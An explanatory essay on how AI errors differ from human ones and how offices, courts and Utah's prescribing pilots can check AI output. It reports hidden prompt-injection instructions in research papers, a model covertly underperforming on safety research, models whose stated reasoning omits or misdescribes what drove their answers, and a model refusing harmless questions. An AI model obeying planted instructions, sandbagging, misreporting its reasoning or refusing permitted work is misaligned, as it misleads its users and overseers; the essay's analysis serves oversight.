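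Some tasks have no right answer because the best choice depends on someone's priorities. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic decisions and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. In one decision, a person with 100 tokens chooses how many to give to a stranger. Participants gave 27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32. GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, gave 49. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

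Participants also projected their own preferences, such as generosity or caution, onto the chatbot. They projected them onto other people to a similar extent, but their guesses about people were much more accurate on average. Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting the chatbot's choices. An official who uses an AI system to rank grant applications may therefore assume that it weighs need against merit roughly as they would, and regular use may not correct that assumption.

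He and colleagues think newer models may come closer to what people predict. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, suggests that a gap remains. It reports that the judgements of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are more confident and less varied than people's.

### Strange mistakes and lost trust

Projection can also make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to one of a set of human-approved answers. When Dewey makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

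The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make. For the other, they were stranger mistakes that parents had rated as equally unhelpful. Afterwards, 49% of the first group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and the strangeness of an occasional mistake was a poor guide to the quality of the others.

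A more recent experiment did not find that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The researchers decided in advance whether it would fail one, three or five times, and whether it would fail on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids barely more than errors on hard ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

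Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate AI errors that a human wouldn't make if they can see where those errors occur. People accept that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't write a sentence, because they know what it can do. Participants in the study saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors fairly easy to spot. Parents reading Dewey's odd answers had no such pattern to learn. A clear list of a product's known weaknesses is therefore more useful to an official than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

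### Whether human difficulty predicts AI difficulty now

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and GPT-4o are far behind the models that offices can buy in December 2026, and their scores are no basis for judging a current product. The experiments are about people, whose habits may outlast the models. But those habits can change too, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a mistake. If someone knows nothing about a system, the difficulty of a task for people is a sensible first guess at its difficulty for the system, wherever the two match.

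How closely the questions that are hard for AI match those that are hard for people depends on the task. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test using Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 47% of the puzzles that people got right in all three attempts and 18% of those they got wrong in all three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong in every attempt. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of difficulty of exam questions can be much the same for models as for people, but that the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests.

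In marking, disagreement between human markers may not predict AI errors at all. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on AI scoring of short written answers, found that models did not reliably score worse on the questions human markers disagreed about. Human markers disagree when a question or its marking guide is vague, whereas a model may score an answer wrongly because of a child's spelling. The estimate of the link was imprecise, so a weak one remains possible.

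An official who asks an AI system which tasks people find hard, to check whether it struggles with the same ones, may get an unreliable answer. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard exam questions are for students agreed more with one another than with the students' results. GPT-5 did slightly worse at estimating difficulty than the older GPT-4.1.

### Simple questions, asked sixteen times

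The best recent evidence on simple tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which a team at Google wrote 136 short questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. For example, a model might have to count the mugs without steam in a picture or follow a fussy formatting rule. The team put each question to 18 models six times.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row, four times for each of its four versions. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

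Some of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors were not fully random. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. An official can find the first kind of error by testing a task once, but the second may not appear until the system has been in use for weeks.

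Models that answered one version of a question correctly also could not be relied on to answer the next correctly. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a set of four versions, it usually did so on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can generally count them in a similar one. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a system that reads 50 scanned payslips correctly and then misreads the 51st, which looks no different to the staff.

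People and models also did worst on different kinds of question. The people who tried the candidate questions were least accurate on maths and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%), while the models were most accurate on maths and rule-following (98%) and least accurate on pictures (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image.

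This comparison overstates how odd the models are. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which helps find weak spots but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. The human and model figures also come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. People make mistakes on simple questions too. On the original questions in the final exam, a single person was right 91% of the time, less often than the top models, even though the researchers had already removed questions that too many people failed. The researchers also didn't ask any person the same question 16 times.

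The results are better for an office that works mostly with typed text. The nine leading models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure for questions without images. A court that gives the systems scanned exhibits, hand-drawn plans or photographs is using them where they are weakest, although its staff would probably consider reading a plan the easy part of the job.

### Guesses, legal research and hidden instructions

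A supervisor also relies on junior staff to say when they don't know something. AI products vary widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

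Suppose two products each fail to get 200 questions right out of 1,000. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it gives 118 false answers and declines 82 times. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives eight false answers and declines 192 times. A confident reply from the second product therefore deserves more trust. But the guessing rate doesn't show how many questions a product gets right, and a product with a low rate may just decline more often. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* but had the highest of these four guessing rates, so doing well on one kind of reliability doesn't ensure doing well on another.

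Error rates for legal research tools are harder to keep up to date. The figures of 17% to 33% that the Ninth Circuit cited come from 2024 tests by researchers at Stanford and Yale. Some of the errors were ones that few lawyers would make. When asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, one tool failed to point out that she had joined the majority, and added further false information about the case. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers scored 69%. The comparison did not include Westlaw or Lexis. Average scores like these can help an office choose between a tool and a person, but a lawyer can't use them to identify which answers are wrong.

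People can also cause AI errors deliberately. A language model receives the user's instructions and the document it is working on as one stretch of text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers that contained instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters so that human readers wouldn't notice them. A bidder for a public contract could hide instructions in a tender in the same way.

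A bidder may flatter or mislead human staff too, but a clerk who found the words "recommend this bid" in white text would report the bidder. Developers have trained models to resist such instructions, with some success. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless warned in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely, because the models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Neither a task's difficulty nor a system's past accuracy predicts these errors. A system may summarise a thousand honest tenders correctly and fail on the first dishonest one, because the bidder wrote it to make the system fail.

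### Are AI mistakes a different kind of mistake?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in IEEE Spectrum in January 2025 that AI mistakes differ in kind from human ones. They wrote that human errors tend to occur at the edge of what someone knows, cluster in the same subject and come with signs of ignorance or tiredness. Societies have built their safeguards around those patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes. Language models' errors, they wrote, seem to occur at random, on any subject, and are worded with full confidence, so a model that can solve calculus problems may also produce the claim that cabbages eat goats.

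Evidence from 2026 shows that the leading models fail at some things that almost anyone can do, and that a failure on one question is little help in predicting the result on a near-identical one. But the errors follow some patterns, so "random" is too strong a word for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they cluster heavily in questions that involve pictures, and many recur every time the model gets the same question. Officials can find the limits of these models by testing, but experience with staff is a poor guide to where those limits lie.

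Whether the claim about confidence is true now depends on the product. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, and GPT-6.2 Astra often does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the wrong answers examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a useful warning that an answer is wrong.

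Many AI errors also resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders themselves pointed out that models, like people answering a survey, can respond differently to small changes in wording, and that some con artists' tricks work on models too. In the Google test, more than half of the counting errors were off by one. Some models gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the researchers had changed a key detail, a mistake that people in a hurry also make. When the researchers asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

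In court, human errors can also look like AI errors. In the Gutierrez case, a judge spent months finding out that a paralegal, not an AI system, had made the errors. A single mistake is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or an AI system made it, and an AI mistake that looks human doesn't show that the system's other mistakes will occur where a person's would. A judge who finds a plausible misreading of a statute in an AI memo might forgive it as a new clerk's mistake, then look for similar errors only in the hard parts of the argument. The next error could just as well be in a date that the system copied from a scanned exhibit.

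## Checking AI output as one would check an assistant's work

Most supervisors do not redo a junior's work from scratch. They check that the draft makes sense, ask how the junior reached a surprising conclusion, rely on checks that colleagues have already made, and have someone else read important work too. These shortcuts work fairly well because a person's mistakes usually leave signs, but an AI system's mistakes often leave different signs or none.

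### Reading for sense

In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, had to decide whether an insurer could withhold certain documents in the insurance dispute Lacey v. State Farm. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed him special master, someone who handles part of a case for the court. The plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief. Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities it cited, looked them up to learn more, and found that some did not exist. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, at least two of the cases were invented, and several quotations were false. He wrote that he had almost put the false material into a judicial order.

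Wilner could not have found these errors by reading the brief alone. One long false quotation was attributed to a real decision and seemed to support the plaintiff strongly, and he acknowledged that the brief's account of the law was close to correct. He found the errors because he was interested enough to look up the cases on Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

In human work, good prose is some evidence of good research, because a junior who is careful with sentences is usually careful with citations too. If careful juniors hand in a polished memo nine times in ten and careless ones three times in ten, a polished memo triples the odds that its writer was careful. But if an AI tool writes equally polished prose whether its citations are real or invented, the polish does not change the odds that they are real.

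Fluent writing had already misled a lawyer in 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made invented citations famous. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research and write a court filing for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline over a knee injury, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that LoDuca read the filing for "flow" and large grammatical errors but opened none of the cases it cited. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

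Judge Castel found that the invented decisions looked superficially real. But in one of them, Varghese, the plaintiff's name changed partway through, and Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". A careful reader could therefore have caught this fake without searching a legal database. Models now write far more coherently, so readers can expect fewer such clues.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that the cases language models invent often favour the user who asked the question. A supervisor may reasonably credit a thorough search when a junior finds a case that fits the argument perfectly, but when a language model supplies one, the fit is a reason to look the case up at once.

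### Asking the system about its own work

A supervisor who doubts a citation will usually ask the junior where it came from. Schwartz asked ChatGPT similar questions, including whether Varghese was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

It is less clear that this answer misled him. In his first sworn statement, Schwartz said that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In a later one, he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the false answer confirmed his suspicion. By that account, he learned something from the reply only because he already had better evidence that it was false. Castel treated the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith.

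Schwartz had also searched for the Varghese case himself and failed to find it. That was a good check, but he dismissed the result, telling the judge he had supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to get. He had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", not a junior colleague, and a search engine doesn't make up the documents it finds. Comparing the system with a tool can therefore mislead a lawyer as badly as comparing it with a person.

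Asking a model to explain an answer has a related weakness, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it had written before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

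In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum with how the model had computed it. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. Newer models may explain themselves more accurately, but an official who reads a sensible explanation still can't tell from the text alone whether it is accurate.

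People's accounts of their own reasoning are not very reliable either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. A junior's explanation is useful to a supervisor mainly because the junior can hand over search notes and the judgment itself, and risks being caught in a lie.

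An official can ask for the same sort of material from an AI product. Many products keep a log of the searches they ran and the documents they retrieved. The software around the model records each search and retrieval as it happens, so the log is better evidence than the model's description of what it did. The log shows that the product retrieved a document, but not whether the answer represents it correctly.

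A comparison with staff may fit one other problem. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that a model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, as a reluctant employee might.

### Assuming that someone has already checked

When several people in an office handle the same work, each tends to assume that someone before them checked it. In the Lacey case, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at another firm, who put the material into the brief. They did not know he had used AI and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations.

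The lawyer said in a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are professional legal products, which may have made the outline seem safer than it was. The declaration does not identify which tool produced the errors.

In 2026 a lawyer assumed that the software had done the checking. State Farm was again the defendant, but this time its own lawyers submitted the invented cases, in a dispute over rebuilding a fire-damaged house near Los Angeles. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that the homeowner's lawyers found the errors. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*, the lawyer responsible had used Irys, an AI product for legal work, and failed to verify some of its citations.

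A State Farm lawyer said she had believed that the AI tool Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer's own review found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings. The judge fined her $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

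Her belief was mistaken but not absurd, since some legal products do search a database and some do check citations. Brinsa notes that the current Irys documentation describes case search and citation checking as separate functions, though this does not establish which functions she had or used. A "citation check" may also mean confirming that a case exists, that a quotation is accurate, or that later courts have not overruled the decision.

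A trained paralegal asked to check a brief will know roughly what that involves, but an AI product does only the checks its maker built and the user switched on. An office should therefore ask the supplier which database the product searches, what its citation check covers, and whether the check runs automatically. The office can test the supplier's answers by entering a few invented citations.

### Adding a second reader

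For important work, a supervisor often asks another person to read the draft. The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses a share $p$ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is $r$. A correlation of 0 means that one reader's misses have no bearing on the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

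$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The term $p^2$ is what chance alone would give, and the rest comes from the readers' shared weaknesses. If each reader misses 10% of errors, the results are:

| Correlation | Share both miss | Missed out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Suppose two readers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second reader will then miss 55% of the errors the first one missed. The second reading still removes almost half of the remaining errors, but if there were 1,000 to begin with, 55 will be left, rather than the 10 an office would expect if the readers' misses were independent. Human colleagues are not fully independent either, because they share training and may both skim the same dull appendix. With AI, an office can easily create the extreme case by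 accident if it asks the same model to write a memo and then review it.

Recent measurements suggest that different models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI "judges", models asked to pick the better of two responses. The judges based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar figure, about 7.4, for an error rate of 8%.

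These models come from three different companies, so buying the second checker from another supplier may help less than an office expects. The researchers found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's own models. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find more overlap between models from the same developer, but it also found more between accurate models, which an office would prefer to buy.

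Larger groups of models have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth from the average correlation $\bar{\rho}$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The errors of ten AI judges built from smaller models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The small models shared few errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07) but made many more errors. A mixed group of 11 judges voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the first test. An official who adds a weak AI judge for variety can therefore get a worse result.

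Picking the better response is a different task from finding errors in a memo, so 0.56 does not measure $r$ for legal checking. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the overlap, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same item. But tests on other tasks also show overlapping errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

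Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because different models can miss the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which examined models' internal activity instead of their written answers, found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model missed 10% of errors, that reduction would lower the share both miss from about 4.2% to 3.3%.

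Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewing more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different company's model together found 56.7%. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by a top model from another company, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. The study was small and done by one researcher, and some of its records of Claude's reviews are hard to verify.

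### People who read the answer first

A human reviewer has different weaknesses from a language model, so their errors should be less correlated. But a reviewer who sees the AI system's answer first may adopt its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to overlook problems the machine didn't flag and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong.

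In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast scans into standard categories of cancer risk, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists saw no suggestions from a human colleague, so the experiment can't show that people defer more to machines than to one another. People also defer to colleagues, as LoDuca did when he trusted Schwartz.

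Reviewers may also relax as a system improves. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model to show that people who overrate an AI system can reduce their own effort so much that a better system leads to worse results. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 10% of files and the reviewer catches 80% of them, which leaves errors in 2% of files. If the office then buys a system that makes mistakes in only 5% of files, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only half of them, errors remain in 2.5% of files. This result is theoretical, and it disappears when people judge the system's ability correctly.

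Reviewing less is dangerous because the reviewer has no good way to tell how many errors got through. A year without complaints may mean that the system made no mistakes or that nobody noticed them. An office can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some, as Song did, and counting how many they catch. It should remove any planted errors they miss before the work goes out.

As a precaution, reviewers can write down a provisional answer before seeing the system's, as one judge already does before reading a clerk's memo. The radiologists had no such record to compare with the system's suggestion. This takes a little extra time, so it suits important decisions, such as whether to refuse a benefit, better than routine letters.

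### The time that checking takes

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the net benefit of AI in legal practice is often negligible, because the more work a lawyer hands over to an AI system, the more the lawyer has to verify. Whether he is right depends on how much effort checking the work takes compared with doing it.

Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to research and write a brief with 27 citations, including the time to read the cases. An AI draft takes half an hour to produce and correct for style. Reading the 27 cases at ten minutes each takes another four and a half hours, so the lawyer saves one hour. If nine citations turn out to be bad, as in the Lacey brief, and replacing each takes 20 minutes, the total rises to eight hours, two more than writing the brief without AI.

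The saving is larger when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. An official looking for one clause in 10,000 pages of contracts can check the system's answer by turning to the page. But this confirms only that the clause is there. If the answer is that no such clause exists, confirming it could mean searching all 10,000 pages.

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Qi and Wang describe a trial by METR, a research group, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools were from early 2025 and far weaker than current ones, so the trial is poor evidence of whether AI slows programmers down today. It is still a good reason for an office to time the whole task, including the checking, instead of asking staff whether they feel faster.

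A lawyer who skips the checking often passes the cost to somebody else. Wilner calculated that his own fees for dealing with the false brief came to about $26,100. The defence said it had spent nearly $25,000 on its own brief and the hearing. Wilner ordered the plaintiff's law firms to cover his fees but to pay only $5,000 of the defence's costs.

The burden on courts may grow even if models improve. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented or misstated 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier versions. At that rate, a brief with 27 citations would contain nearly two bad ones on average. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less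 well-known ones that take longer to verify.

### Checks that suit the system

A better check compares the output with something the model did not produce, which is why looking up a case in a legal database is a strong check. A database has faults, such as missing judgments, but they are unrelated to why a language model invents a plausible name, so the correlation in the second-reader calculation would be close to zero.

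Different errors need different checks. Liu and colleagues divide false legal citations into five kinds, and tested how many of each an AI checker could find. Their checker used GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web:

| Error | How a person can find it | Share the AI checker found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | Compare the names | 97.1% |
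| The page number is wrong | Open the official version at that page | 18.2% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | Search the judgment for the exact words | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | Read the judgment | 84.0% |

The checker scored low on page numbers mainly because free databases often leave out the official ones. It also found more than ten citation errors that people had left in briefs written before AI was widely used. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind the test, explains that the researchers inserted most of the errors themselves and made them much more common than in real filings. The percentages also don't count false alarms, each of which would take up a lawyer's time.

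These results suggest that software should look up every citation, which takes seconds, and send the failures to a person, who can use the time saved to read the real cases. The checker caught only 84% of unsupported claims, which is too few for it to replace that reading.

When an AI system edits a document, the citations also have to be checked after its last edit, even if that edit was supposed to change only punctuation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) describes another case from 2025, in which a lawyer found authorities on Westlaw and then used Microsoft's Copilot to correct the grammar and improve the sentences. False citations appeared in the brief. A supervisor who asks a colleague to tidy the prose doesn't expect new cases to appear in it, and so might not check the citations again.

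Finding one invented case should also prompt a check of all the others. When Wilner told the lawyers that he could not confirm two authorities, they deleted those two and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The two missing cases were evidence that the whole outline was unreliable, because a typing mistake, which could be fixed on its own, would not produce an invented judgment. A note on the outline saying that AI had helped write it would have given the lawyers who received it a reason to check it before filing.

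Offices that process thousands of records can't check each one against its source, so they should check a random sample that covers easy files as well as difficult ones. If an official checks $n$ randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below $3/n$. After 300 records without errors, for example, the rate is probably below 1%, as long as the office keeps using the same model on the same kind of document. In a batch of 20,000 payslips, that could still mean almost 200 people with the wrong income on file.

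## Licensing and probation for AI in medicine and other professions

Professions usually let newcomers work independently only gradually. A future doctor studies, passes exams, practises under supervision and then receives a licence, which a board can suspend. Some regulators are now using parts of this process for AI systems. In Utah, AI systems prepare prescriptions under agreements that require less review by doctors as the number of patients grows.

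### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI system to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The system assesses photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions, then picks a treatment from an approved list.

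ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

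The state's own description differs in some details. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. Before the company can move to the second stage, physicians must have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time, and the system must have caught every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that should remove the patient from the automated process. If a patient later suffers serious harm, physicians go back to approving every prescription in advance.

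Trainee doctors in the United States gain independence in a similar order. After medical school, they spend at least three years in supervised hospital training, called residency. The council that accredits these programmes distinguishes between supervisors who are with the trainee, those who are immediately available, and those who review a case after treatment. Trainees get more freedom as senior doctors judge them ready for it.

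Utah is considering the comparison between AI systems and trainee doctors as a basis for future rules, but has not adopted it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists "Physician Licensure" as one of four long-term ideas for regulating medical AI. Under this idea, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor its "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then police it. The other three ideas are practice under a physician's oversight, clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a model's life. Utah's published answers about the Nolla pilot don't call it a residency, and they state that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession".

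A regulator has to learn far more from supervised cases when licensing an AI system than when licensing a doctor. A senior doctor who watches a resident treat 100 patients also knows that the resident has a medical degree and has passed exams on conditions that none of the 100 had. That background is a fair guide to how the resident will handle the next unusual patient. An AI system's exam results are a much weaker guide to its performance on other tasks.

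### The earlier pilot on renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot covers only renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The state signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. A patient confirms their identity, photographs the old label or bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

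*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the signed text, requires physicians to approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and to review every decision after it is made for the next 1,000. They then check between 5% and 10% each month. The agreement partly treats the software as a practitioner by applying the state's rules for telehealth providers to it, with several exceptions, but a licensed physician remains the named prescriber.

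The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In spring 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that its safeguards were "designed to replicate the standard of care" and that physicians were still approving every renewal. The board and the state's AI office have since set up a joint working group.

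About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits. Results from the first five months followed in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9%. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and the others overcautious.

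Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not found the renewal appropriate, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send the second physician some of the renewals that the first had accepted, since automation bias may have led the first to accept too many. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

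Disagreement doesn't always mean that the system is wrong, because doctors disagree with one another too. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state's AI office therefore expects companies to compare how often reviewers disagree with the system to how often they disagree with each other. A system that differs from two physicians on 9% of renewals is doing well if they differ from each other on 10%, but badly if they differ on only 1%. According to the state's slides, reviewers in Doctronic's early data agreed with the system as often as with each other.

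### What a run of clean cases can show

Suppose an AI system gets a share $p$ of its prescriptions wrong. The chance that a run of $n$ cases contains no errors is $(1-p)^n$. An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions therefore has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Setting that chance to 5% gives the same $3/n$ limit on the error rate that applies to random checks of records:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

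After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. The table applies the same calculation to Doctronic and to Legion Health, a second renewal pilot that covers psychiatric medicines.

| Stage | Cases | Highest likely error rate if none is wrong | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval in advance | 100 | 3% | 90% |
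| Doctronic and Legion, approval in advance | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Nolla, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| Doctronic and Legion, review afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the error rates in the third column double. Nolla also has the fewest supervised cases, even though its system diagnoses patients and starts treatment, which the state considers a heavier clinical responsibility than renewing a prescription.

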